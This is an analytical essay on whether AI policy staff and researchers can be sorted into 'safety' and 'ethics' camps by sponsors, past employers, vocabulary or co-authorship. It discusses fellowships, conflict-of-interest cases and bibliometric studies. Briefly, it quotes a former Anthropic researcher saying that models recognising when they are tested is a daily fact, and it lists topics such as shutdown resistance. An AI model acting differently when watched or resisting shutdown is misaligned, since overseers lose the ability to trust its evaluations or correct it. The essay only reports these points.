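In 2025 the conservative Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* criticised Horizon over export controls. It presented these controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China, as a goal of effective altruists. The critics in Politico's coverage, including Deborah Raji, had instead feared that fellows would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and privacy, and help the leading AI companies by promoting licences that smaller rivals could not afford.

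The Examiner first cited two profiles on Horizon's website. One described a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee as "supporting export controls", and the other described a fellow who had researched them at the Commerce Department's export control bureau. Both fellows received offers to stay in government. The Examiner also noted that Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow, had introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. His office did not reply when asked whether the fellow had worked on it.

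This is weak evidence of a movement at work, because many people support export controls for other reasons. The Examiner itself said that national security hawks favour them. TechCongress' *January 2026 Congressional Innovation Fellows* also lists export controls among the interests of a fellow assigned to the Republican staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. He has a different sponsor, which makes it harder to treat that interest as a sign of effective altruism.

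The Examiner also reported evidence against its own suggestion. Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats, and the conservative Heritage Foundation had also taken fellows. A source close to Horizon said that fellows held a wide range of views on export controls and effective altruism. The Examiner added that some fellows had published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI and against heavy regulation. The essays are better evidence because readers can check them, while the source may have wanted to protect Horizon.

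The Examiner repeated Stretton's 2023 remark that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress", although its own story was about a movement that wanted to limit where chipmakers could sell. So the same fellowship appeared first as a way to help large AI companies and then as a way to restrict part of the industry. Fellows could have done some of both, but if people can draw such different predictions from the sponsor's name, they can't use it to work out a fellow's position.

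Forlini reported that the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" online in September 2026 as part of the Trump administration's attacks on effective altruism. Less than two months earlier, Horizon had listed the same department in its announcement as one of the places where its former fellows were working.

### Fellows on technology companies' money

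If the label depended on the sponsor's interests, fellows with corporate sponsors should have attracted the same label or one just as strong. Two months after writing Politico's October article, Brendan Bordelon reported on such fellows in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (2023), which described six AI fellows whom the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) had just placed in the Senate. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35 per cent of the programme's money. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who advised both Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI, had proposed the programme to the head of AAAS over dinner in July and asked friends at the companies to contribute.

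AAAS has sent scientists to Congress and federal agencies for fifty years. Most of the money has come from the government, science foundations and non-profits, so corporate funding on this scale was a departure. Its chief programme officer said that the companies had no say in who became a fellow or where fellows were placed. Horizon had defended its own programme in much the same way in October.

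Stretton again objected that the arrangement was a conflict of interest, saying most people would worry if Bank of America or Chase funded staff on the Banking Committee. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute warned about technology firms' record of using money to gain an unfair advantage. Zach Graves, who ran a right-of-centre technology policy group, was harsher about two Congressional Black Caucus Foundation fellowships named after Google and Facebook, a practice he thought was probably legal but "almost certainly" unethical.

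These critics were as severe as those in October, but they accused the companies of buying influence and said almost nothing about what the fellows believed. Nobody in Bordelon's article described the AAAS fellows as homogeneous or tied them to a movement, even though two had worked at large technology companies. The difference probably comes from the sponsors. Because a company's interest is money, a critic can object to the arrangement without guessing what anyone believes. Open Philanthropy's best-known interest was an idea, so critics looked for that idea in the fellows.

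TechCongress faced neither accusation. It began with money from Reid Hoffman, LinkedIn's co-founder, but by 2023 it had stopped taking corporate money and relied on foundations such as Knight and Ford. Its founder, Travis Moore, said an applicant who wanted to work only on AI was "a red flag". Ford also funds institutes such as DAIR, so an observer could have labelled TechCongress fellows ethics partisans by the same reasoning that linked Horizon fellows to safety. Bordelon instead presented the Ford money as part of the programme's effort to avoid conflicts of interest.

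Horizon gave $150,000 to help AAAS launch its AI fellowship, and Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* records another $240,000 from Horizon to TechCongress. Heinrich and Rounds each had both a Horizon fellow and an AAAS fellow. Sorting these fellows by sponsor would have put colleagues in the same office into different camps, even though Horizon had helped pay for both programmes.

### Research fellowships

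Some fellowships train researchers instead of supplying staff to government. GovAI, formerly the Centre for the Governance of AI, runs such fellowships in Britain and Washington, each lasting about three months. According to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026), each fellow completes an AI governance project under expert supervision and gets to know others in the field. One member of Horizon's first class had already been a GovAI fellow.

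A research fellowship may have more opportunity to influence fellows than a Horizon placement, because the organisation that chooses them also arranges their supervision. Its influence is also easier to check, since readers can compare what a fellow wrote before and after. GovAI says that some of its winter fellows extended their earlier work while others moved to entirely new subjects. The fellowship cannot have created the first group's original interest. The second group did change subject, but many may have applied because they already wanted to, and a new subject need not mean a new opinion.

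### Telling selection from influence

Researchers could separate selection from the fellowship's influence by surveying fellows before and after the programme, and asking applicants who narrowly missed a place the same questions at the same times. Suppose 60 per cent of fellows ranked catastrophic risk as their main concern at the start and 75 per cent did at the end. If the rejected applicants also moved from 60 to 75 per cent, the likely cause would be events in AI that affected everybody. If they stayed at 60, the fellowship would probably have changed some minds.

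The answers at the start would also show whether Horizon or the applicants did the selecting. If accepted applicants were much more worried than rejected ones, Horizon's choices would be the likely reason, even if it didn't deliberately test for belief. If both groups were equally worried but far more so than similar engineers who never applied, the applicants would have selected themselves. Researchers would then need to compare fellows in different placements, because a year in a senator's office could change someone's views more than ten weeks of part-time training. They would have to combine several years of fellows to get a large enough sample, and promise the fellows anonymity because Horizon pays their salaries.

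Critics and supporters have used a different kind of evidence. Politico and the Examiner relied on funding, placements and interviews. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an evaluation for donors, drew on interviews with several fellows and with people who work in policy. It found that every fellow who had finished by then had stayed in policy or public service. Horizon's more recent figure is over 90 per cent. The choice of fellows matters because most remain in the field for years, but these figures do not show what the fellows thought when they arrived or whether they changed their minds.

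Horizon may already hold some of the missing data, because its applicants answer written questions before it trains or pays them. The answers from rejected applicants would be as useful as those from accepted ones.

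## What does a past employer show?

A former employer stays on a researcher's CV permanently. Critics who mention someone's "ties" to an AI company may mean a job that ended years ago, shares the person still owns, an unpaid seat on a governing body, or a current salary. Shares and current roles can create a conflict of interest whatever the person believes. A past job alone is mainly evidence of someone's beliefs or loyalties, and that evidence is often weak.

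### Four kinds of tie

A past job can leave friendships, loyalty, habits of thought or a grudge. People can't remove these effects by selling an asset or resigning from a post, so governments mostly wait for them to fade. USDA's *Subpart E*, a guide to impartiality for staff of the US agriculture department, describes an official who left a company two months ago and has cut every connection with it, even moving his retirement savings. He is still not allowed to recommend that company for a contract, because a reasonable person could question his impartiality.

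The rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), covers anyone the official has served within the last year as an employee, consultant, director or trustee, among other roles. An agency can make an exception if its need for the official's help outweighs the concern that people may question its fairness. The Department of Justice looks back further than a year for senior officials. For people who received certain special payments from the former employer, the period is two years, according to the regulations on CustomsMobile. These limits apply to specific matters in which the former employer is a party, such as a contract, so someone who had just left an AI company could still work on AI policy in general.

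Shares and options give a former employee a reason to want the company's value to rise, even years after leaving. The usual remedy is to sell them or give them up. *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, describes how the department handled the investments of Hogarth, who in June 2023 became chair of what is now the AI Security Institute. He sold his shares in Anthropic and two other AI companies within the institute's scope at the price they were worth when he took office, so he could not profit from any later rise in their value. He also agreed to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest, and not to share what he learned as chair with his business contacts.

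The direction of a financial interest matters too. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the dangers of AI, two months before his shares would have vested. He told Axios that he no longer stood to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). He still had equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, but his warning was about the whole industry, and OpenAI's shares would probably lose value if governments acted on it. If he had criticised only Anthropic, readers might have wondered whether he wanted to help its rival.

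A current unpaid role gives a person no income to protect, but it can involve duties to the organisation, confidential information and a personal stake in its reputation. The person can manage the conflict of interest by recusing themselves from particular decisions, or end it by resigning. A current paid role adds a salary and a manager. Recusal works if the two jobs rarely overlap, but if they overlap constantly, the person may have to give one up.

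### Collin Burns and the American testing agency

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests the most advanced AI models. It was called the AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead it, but he was out within days.

There are two accounts of why Burns was removed. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, cites a Washington Post report that officials asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* also attributes his removal to his Anthropic ties, and says he lasted four days. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that the Commerce Department thanked Burns for his willingness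 to serve and said it had decided to move in a different direction. While Burns was still being onboarded, the department chose Chris Fall, who had led the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term.

The accounts differ on whether Burns ever took office. Mitchell's article originally said Burns would leave CAISI, but a later version omitted that wording. The accounts conflict less over why the department no longer wanted him, because "a different direction" fits almost any reason, including the one the Post reported. The department praised Fall's scientific leadership but gave no reason for dropping Burns.

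If the Post was right, the White House was probably more worried about loyalty than about Burns's opinions on AI risk. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, had declared the company a "supply chain risk". The administration's campaign against effective altruism came five months later. Anyone who wanted to know what Burns thought about AI could have read his research. At OpenAI he was first author on a 2023 paper about whether weak AI models can supervise stronger ones, a question that matters if AI becomes too capable for people to check.

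None of the three articles mentions whether Burns still owned shares in Anthropic or OpenAI, or had agreed to sell them. American criminal law bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, so if he had kept Anthropic shares, he could not normally have overseen tests of its models. Even without shares, the one-year rule would have kept him out of specific dealings with Anthropic unless the department made an exception. That would have been awkward at an agency that deals with only a few companies. It is a respectable reason to prefer another candidate, but the department did not give it.

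The administration did not object to industry careers in general. Revolving Door Project's *PCAST is Another Lever of Corporate Influence* (2026) complains that Trump filled his science advisory council with billionaires and people from large technology and cryptocurrency companies. The venture capitalist David Sacks co-chairs the council. A stricter standard for CAISI would be defensible, since its staff test particular companies' products while the council gives advice. But the reported objection to Burns concerned one company that was in a dispute with the government.

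Fall resigned after three months. A Commerce official told Axios, in *Trump AI security agency head resigns*, that the appointment had always been temporary. Arvind Raman, who heads the standards institute that houses CAISI, took over as acting director. The agency still had no permanent head on 13 August, when the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna wrote to the Commerce Secretary asking for an explanation of reports that the White House had ousted both Burns and Fall. In the letter, summarised in House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026), he also asked about reports that CAISI had been blocked from publishing its model assessments. Burns's former employer can't explain all this turmoil, since much of it happened after he left CAISI.

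### Jason Matheny and Matt Clifford

Jason Matheny became head of RAND in July 2022, according to the *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023) that he submitted to Congress. He was also one of the first five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has the power to choose some of the company's directors and eventually most of them. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trustees as "financially disinterested", so his position is closest to a current unpaid role. That description rules out a financial stake in the company but leaves open whether trustees receive a fee.

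Even without shares, Matheny had responsibilities to two organisations whose work overlapped, because he helped oversee an AI company while running RAND, which advised the government on AI. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that RAND had helped prepare. Senator Ted Cruz later accused RAND of having an "outsized role" in drafting it, in a letter to Matheny published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). RAND's spokesperson had said it only provided initial recommendations for some provisions.

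Matheny left the trust in December 2023. Anthropic said he wanted "to preempt any potential conflicts of interest" with RAND's policy work, according to a statement quoted in the discussion below Stein-Perlman (2024), *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. But RAND had worked on the executive order before he left, so the overlap already existed, though this does not show that Matheny favoured Anthropic.

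That same month, *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (Schreckinger, 2023), a Politico newsletter, discussed RAND staff who feared that the institution was spreading effective altruism's ideas after taking Open Philanthropy's money. Schreckinger interviewed his colleague Brendan Bordelon, who thought the "bigger issue" was the links between RAND's leaders and an ideological movement. Neither journalist mentioned the trust in the interview, although the trust gave Matheny a direct role in overseeing an AI company, and that role was easier to verify than his beliefs.

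Other think tank leaders have since held the same position. Richard Fontaine, who heads CNAS, became a trustee, and Anthropic said that new trustees had no financial stake in the company. The trust's internal rules aim to balance the trustees' independence with "a close working relationship" with the company, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. That relationship could influence a trustee even without a financial stake. A trustee may also later take a paid job at the company. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former president of the Carnegie Endowment, joined the trust in January 2026 and left it to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. That move alone does not show that the prospect of a job affected his decisions as a trustee.

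Paul Christiano, another of the first trustees, stepped down in April 2024 to become head of AI safety at the agency that later chose Burns. The one-year rule covers former trustees as well as former employees, so their appointments raised similar questions about impartiality. Christiano took up his post, but Burns lost his under a different president.

Matt Clifford's tie to Anthropic was a current paid job. In September 2026 he became its managing director for international affairs, responsible for its work with governments outside North America. He had written the British government's AI action plan and was the founding chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends British public money on ambitious research. He intended to remain ARIA's chair.

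Anthropic said that Clifford would recuse himself from any matter involving the company, under an arrangement agreed with ARIA and the business ministry, and that ARIA's executives decided on procurement and spending within programmes (Figueiredo, 2026, *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*). Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, called the arrangement a "clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the AI minister dated 4 September (House of Commons, 2026, *AI safety and ARIA governance*). Much of ARIA's research involves AI, so Clifford would still have overseen work that could affect Anthropic's business or its rivals, even if he stayed out of decisions about the company. Onwurah also asked how the government would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic, and whether some conflicts were too serious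 for recusal.

Clifford announced his resignation from ARIA on 7 September, five days after joining Anthropic. He said he did not want his new role to distract from ARIA's work, but the Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. Stan notes in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (2026) that the same facts support both accounts. Also on 7 September, Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee, asked ministers in the committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026) to publish their assessment of the conflict of interest.

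The MPs wrote nothing in their letters about what Clifford believed, and they would have had the same objection if he thought AI was harmless. The ministry had initially let him combine a public post with a job he was just starting, whereas the White House reportedly removed Burns over a job he had already left.

### Former Google ethics staff and AI Now

Observers treat a past job on the ethics side in much the same way. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led Google's Ethical AI team. Gebru left in December 2020 after managers told her to withdraw the "Stochastic Parrots" paper or remove Google employees' names from it. She says Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Google fired Mitchell the following February, saying she had broken its conduct and data security rules. Press reports at the time said she had been searching her messages for evidence of how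 the company had treated Gebru.

Supporters see these departures as a reason to trust the researchers, and DAIR mentioned Gebru's when it announced its launch. People who dislike the researchers' conclusions can instead suspect a grudge. Losing a well-paid job over a paper is decent evidence that Gebru meant what she wrote, but neither the loss nor a grudge would show whether the paper is right.

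Mitchell's next employer is more relevant to a conflict of interest. When she criticised the pause letter in 2023, she worked for Hugging Face, whose business depends on openly shared AI models. Rules on such models could affect that business, so she had a current interest that her old job at Google did not give her. Readers could reasonably want to know about it when she comments on those rules, just as they would want to know that Anthropic pays a safety researcher's salary.

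Google has also employed people with very different worries about AI. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, left in May 2023 to speak freely about the danger of machines more intelligent than people. Meredith Whittaker, who also used to work at Google and co-founded AI Now, told Fast Company that month that she was disappointed he had not supported Gebru and Mitchell when they took risks. She was judging Hinton by what he had done at Google, which is more informative than the fact that he worked there, though his silence then doesn't show whether his warning was correct.

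AI Now shows how misleading an employer's name can be. When Whittaker and Kate Crawford founded it in 2017, Whittaker worked at Google and Crawford at Microsoft Research. Their institute became one of the best-known critics of large technology companies, though an observer judging by their employers would have expected them to defend those companies. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition and consumer law, brought in Whittaker and two colleagues from AI Now, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, as advisers.

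Someone who wants tougher regulation would see time at AI Now as a qualification for such a post, while a technology company could see it as a sign that an adviser had already made up her mind. Both views have some basis. AI Now is small and has a declared interest in corporate power, so a job there is better evidence of a person's views than a job at Google, which employs people for many unrelated reasons. It is still weak evidence of whether she thinks AI could cause human extinction. The American impartiality rules would not resolve the company's complaint, because they restrict work on matters involving a former employer, not strong opinions about an industry.

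### Colleagues who disagree

The label "former Anthropic researcher" fits both Coxon and Yao Shunyu, but it doesn't show that they left for different reasons. Coxon feared that competition would push companies into cutting corners on safety, although he said he had not seen Anthropic do so. Yao, who had worked on Anthropic's Claude models, moved to Google DeepMind and attributed about 40 per cent of his decision to Anthropic's anti-China stance, according to mayaakim's *Same Stance, Different Dance*.

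Anthropic's reputation for caution also does not mean that safety advocates agree with it. In October 2026, some of them attacked a bill that the company had drafted, arguing that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Their reaction was described as "viscerally angry", and Anthropic promised to revise the bill, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. An observer who assumed that all of Anthropic's former staff supported the AI safety camp's policies would not have known which side of this dispute to put them on.

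Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so governments also have few other places to find people with direct experience of building them. Outside researchers can test a finished model, but employees can watch it change during training and see results that the company never publishes. Coxon told Axios that models recognising when someone is testing them had become "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". An agency such as CAISI has to design tests that still work on such models. If it rejected everyone who had worked at a leading AI company, it would exclude many of the people who know the problem best, including those who resigned because of it.

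## Can vocabulary and co-authorship place a researcher in a camp?

Vocabulary and co-authorship look like fairer evidence than funders and employers because they come from the research itself rather than the researcher's career, and a computer can count them in thousands of papers. Roytburg and Miller measured who writes with whom in AI ethics and AI safety, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the words and problems in the two fields. Both pairs found a divide, but neither asked researchers what they believed, and both chose labels or samples that partly guaranteed the result.

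### Labelling papers by keyword

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Nine cover artificial intelligence or language processing in general. The other three are AIES and FAccT, the main conferences on AI ethics, and SaTML, on secure and trustworthy machine learning. The sample leaves out preprints, which authors post online before peer review.

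The search for relevant papers used 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, drawn from surveys of each field. The safety list includes "reward hacking", "existential risk" and "red teaming", but also everyday research terms such as "testing" and "validation". The ethics list includes "algorithmic bias", "racism" and "labor rights", along with "copyright" and "AI governance".

Roytburg and Miller tested the keywords on 225 papers whose subject they already knew. The keywords matched 91 per cent of the safety papers and 80 per cent of the ethics papers. They also matched many papers that didn't belong, with error rates of 41 per cent for safety and 56 per cent for ethics. The researchers therefore had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the titles and abstracts and reject papers whose main topic was neither field. It rejected almost half of them, which left 6,442 papers. In a sample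 of 120 decisions, the model agreed with one human annotator 109 times and with the other 113 times.

The study used the language model only to select papers, and assigned each paper to a field by its keywords. A paper's score is the number of safety keywords it matches divided by the number it matches from both lists, so three safety keywords and one ethics keyword give 0.75. A paper that scores 1 is "pure" safety, one that scores 0 is "pure" ethics, and anything in between is mixed. An ethics paper that used the safety keyword "validation" once would count as mixed. Authors are scored the same way, using all their papers in the sample.

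| | Pure safety | Pure ethics | Mixed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,874 (44.6%) | 2,959 (45.9%) | 609 (9.5%) | 6,442 |
| Authors with one paper | 8,401 (52.1%) | 6,261 (38.8%) | 1,464 (9.1%) | 16,126 |
| Authors with two or more papers | 1,233 (27.0%) | 1,003 (22.0%) | 2,328 (51.0%) | 4,564 |

### Why half of the repeat authors are mixed

Only 9 per cent of authors with one paper are mixed, compared with 51 per cent of those with two or more. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, because a single keyword from the other list permanently makes an author mixed. If a safety researcher has a 10 per cent chance of using an ethics keyword in each paper, her chance of being counted as mixed rises to 41 per cent after five papers and 65 per cent after ten, even if her interests never change.

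Stray words probably don't explain all the mixed authors. About 9.5 per cent of papers are mixed, so an author would need seven papers to have an even chance of a mixed one. Few of the 4,564 authors are likely to have written that many on these subjects, so a good number must have written some papers that count as safety and others that count as ethics. It is harder to tell how many of them really worked in both fields, since one ambiguous keyword is enough to make a paper "pure".

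The neat division into two fields depends heavily on authors about whom there is little data. Someone who read one paper by each author could nearly always label that author clearly, but reading a second or third paper would often make the label unclear.

### What 83 per cent homophily means

Roytburg and Miller studied a network in which a link joins two authors who have written a paper together. They left out everyone with only one paper and found that homophily, the share of links that join members of the same group, was 83.1 per cent among the other 4,564 authors. They concluded that over four in five collaborations were between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics". In the abstract of the version they published in July 2026, they still report that over 80 per cent of collaborations were within one field or the other.

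That is hard to reconcile with their own table, where most of these authors are mixed. They don't explain how mixed authors enter the calculation, but most of the answer follows from their other figures. Of the links involving a safety author, 73.5 per cent stayed within safety, and of those involving an ethics author, 68.2 per cent stayed within ethics. So for every 100 links between the fields, there were about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics. That makes 491 links out of 591 within a field, or 83.1 per cent. This calculation works only if every author is counted as either safety or ethics, with no separate group for mixed authors. The same calculation reproduces their figures for papers.

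About 17 per cent of the co-authorship links cross between the fields. If Roytburg and Miller had reached two groups by leaving out the mixed authors, no links would cross and homophily would be 100 per cent. Suppose Ana has written only pure safety papers and Ben only pure ethics papers. Any paper they write together must contain safety keywords, ethics keywords or both, so at least one of them becomes mixed. Two pure authors from opposite fields can therefore never be co-authors in this data. If Roytburg and Miller scored authors as they describe, they must have put each mixed author on one side, presumably the nearer one.

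The 83.1 per cent figure therefore reflects which way authors lean. Someone whose papers matched six safety keywords and four ethics keywords would probably count as a safety author, and a paper she wrote with a pure safety author would count as a collaboration within safety.

### Testing the figure against chance

Roytburg and Miller checked the result against two null models, which are randomised versions of the network. One kept all the links and shuffled the labels among the authors. The other kept each author's number of links but changed whom the links led to. In 1,000 runs of each model, homophily reached the real figure in far fewer than one run in a hundred. They don't give the average for the random versions, but two groups of similar size that mixed at random would have homophily of about 50 per cent.

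However, neither model accounts for co-authors getting their labels partly from the same paper. If two people have two papers each, one of which they wrote together, half of the evidence about each person comes from the joint paper. Their labels will tend to match even if they ignored field when choosing to work together. Shuffling the labels removes this built-in match, so the real network would look more divided than the shuffled ones regardless of how people chose their co-authors. A fairer test would label each member of a pair using only the papers written without the other.

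The figure for papers avoids this problem because each paper's label depends only on its own words. A link joins two papers that share an author. Homophily was 71.2 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent by chance, so people who had written about one field tended to write about it again, as one would expect of specialists. But the divide was far from complete, since 53.5 per cent of the links involving a safety paper led to an ethics paper. Random links would have put that share at about two-thirds.

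### A few well-connected authors

Roytburg and Miller also argue that a small number of people connect the two fields. They looked for the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety author and each ethics author. The 1 per cent of authors with the most connections accounted for 58.0 per cent of these chains, and the top 5 per cent for 88.1 per cent.

With shuffled labels, though, the same groups accounted for 52.9 and 86.4 per cent. Prolific authors appear on many of the shortest chains between any two groups, so only a small part of the concentration is related to ethics and safety. The top 1 per cent's share dropped to zero when Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, which is why they call the connection extremely fragile, but it also dropped to zero in both null models. Their better evidence is that homophily rose from 83.1 to 90.7 per cent when they removed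 400 authors, which suggests that well-connected people do more than their share of work across the fields.

They also counted how many pairs of authors were connected by a chain of five steps or fewer. Among pairs with one author from each field, 16.9 per cent were connected, compared with the 21.5 per cent expected from random labels, which supports the idea of a gap. But only 15.0 per cent of pairs of ethics authors were connected, compared with 23.6 per cent of pairs of safety authors. An ethics author was therefore slightly more likely to be within five steps of a given safety author than of another ethics author. Part of the apparent distance between the fields comes from how loosely ethics authors are connected to each other.

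Even if the figure of 83.1 per cent is taken at face value, about one collaboration in six crosses between the fields. Large author lists further weaken co-authorship as evidence. Deborah Raji, who described Open Philanthropy's network as ideologically homogeneous, co-authored the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 with dozens of others, including Geoffrey Hinton. Roytburg and Miller cite the report as an example of work that concentrates on technical control and existential risk and largely neglects bias. An observer who knew only Raji's co-authors could therefore place her in the safety camp, even though her remarks to Politico could place her among its critics.

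### The words and problems of each field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. For each word in the titles and abstracts, they calculated how much more likely it was to appear in one set than in the other. Ethics papers had more words about racial disparity, injustice, facial recognition and recourse (a person's ability to challenge a decision), as well as "participatory" and "intersectional". Safety papers had more words about catastrophe, software bugs, backdoors hidden in models and inputs unlike anything in the training data. Names of techniques for examining a model's inner workings were also more common in safety papers, such as sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into simpler parts.

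Most of these words indicate a subject or a method, and many researchers could use them whatever they thought about the future of AI. Autoencoders, for example, appeared in both sets. Safety researchers used them to find which concepts a model has learned, and ethics researchers used them to look for bias in what it has learned.

One of the two researchers then assigned each paper up to three risks, working in random order and seeing only the title and abstract, so that author and institution names could not affect the choice. Bias in automated decisions was by far the most common ethics risk, with 843 papers, and poor modelling choices were the most common safety risk, with 282. Recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system repeatedly makes itself more capable, was assigned to 37 papers, resistance to shutdown to 34, and help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons to 21.

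Much of the work in the safety set concerns ordinary reliability, which an engineer could study without any opinion on human extinction. Only some of the papers fit the stereotype of the safety researcher who fears extinction, and even an abstract about shutdown doesn't show how likely its author thinks a disaster is.

The annotator also went through the papers again and could now choose risks from either field's list, whichever set the paper was in. This turned up seven kinds of risk that both fields study:

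- models that nobody can interpret or explain
- systems that don't do what their designers specified
- unreliable benchmarks and results that others can't reproduce
- weak governance
- secrecy about training data
- changes in the data a system encounters
- deliberate misuse

Often, ethics researchers mainly want explanations of AI systems so that people can hold someone accountable after a failure, while safety researchers want them to prevent failures.

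Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that safety and ethics papers have become more alike over time. They used a language model to turn each title and abstract into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings, and compared the lists year by year. Safety papers moved towards the average ethics paper, with no matching movement the other way. Safety researchers may be taking up ethics problems. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more alike, which could explain some of the recent change. The similarity may also have grown because researchers in both fields now study chatbots.

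### Labels built into the samples

Roytburg and Miller defined a safety author as someone who mostly uses safety keywords, so their data can't show how often such a person holds the views that people associate with the safety camp. To test whether vocabulary reveals a researcher's camp, they would have needed to identify the camp some other way.

Safety has no specialist peer-reviewed conference, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had to collect safety and ethics papers differently. For ethics, they took everything AIES and FAccT had published since 2018. For safety, they took 383 papers from an earlier review and added 1,397, mostly from the websites of 35 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, RAND and GovAI. They excluded papers that weren't about AI safety, so affiliation alone didn't qualify a paper, but an author's employer still affected which papers they considered. Any vocabulary shared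 by the safety papers therefore partly reflects how people write at these 35 organisations, so it isn't independent evidence that working at one of them makes someone a safety researcher.

The methods can also give opposite answers for the same work. Roytburg and Miller put "AI governance" and "AI regulation" on their ethics list and also placed governance under ethics in their instructions to the language model. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted governance papers from RAND and GovAI as safety. Their safety set includes *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* and *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*. Under Roytburg and Miller's method, papers on these topics could easily have counted as ethics or mixed. A scholar who studies how to audit AI companies could count as an ethics researcher for a talk at FAccT and as a safety researcher for publishing the same argument through GovAI.

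These data also contain the least about governance scholars. Many publish in law reviews, policy journals and think tank reports, but Roytburg and Miller covered only conferences. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their ethics set misses legal and governance work published elsewhere, and the policy reports in their safety set come from organisations they had already chosen as safety organisations. Neither the 83.1 per cent figure nor the lists of typical words can therefore be applied with much confidence to a law professor who writes about liability for AI.

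A proper test would sample governance scholars from many kinds of institution. Researchers could ask the scholars which risks worry them most, or have readers classify their full papers with names and employers removed. The researchers could then check how often classifying the scholars by keywords and co-authors gave the same result.

### "AI safety" and "AI fairness" in government documents

Governments have also used vocabulary to mark what they support and oppose. In March 2025 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency, issued a new agreement for outside scientists working with its AI Safety Institute. NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of these partners, according to *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a WIRED story republished by EMEA Tribune. It asked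 them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias" and dropped any mention of tools for labelling synthetic content or tracing where content came from.

Biometric Update confirms that NIST removed the three terms, but describes the change more strongly, saying that scientists were instructed to take them out of their objectives. *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) reported that by April the campaign against "ideological bias" had begun to reach both government scientists and their partners.

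NIST thus dropped terms from both camps. Researchers had argued for years about whether safety or fairness deserved more attention, but the administration apparently saw both words as signs of its predecessor's policies. In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would no longer focus on social issues such as bias and disinformation, the subjects closest to ethics (Fortune, 2025). Despite these changes, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh still used the institute as a source of safety papers.

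Politicians can also use a camp's language for another purpose. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order against "ideological agendas" in AI models that the government buys. It described diversity programmes and related ideas as "an existential threat to reliable AI", according to WBHM's *Trump’s new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies*. Anyone who sorted texts by phrases such as "existential threat" could group this order with the safety camp's warnings about human extinction.

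Changes like these make a researcher's vocabulary a poorer guide to their opinions. A scientist in the NIST consortium who stopped writing "AI fairness" in 2025 may have changed research topic or just copied the wording of the new agreement.

### Keyword searches of science grants

The American government has also used keywords to decide which research to stop funding. The best-known list came from the office of Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican. In 2024 his committee staff searched National Science Foundation (NSF) grant descriptions for 699 terms, such as "women", "segregation" and "diversify". In February 2025 he released a database of over 3,400 grants, worth more than $2.05 billion. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz-Led Investigation Uncovers $2 Billion in Woke DEI Grants at NSF* accused the grants of promoting diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes or "neo-Marxist class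 warfare propaganda".

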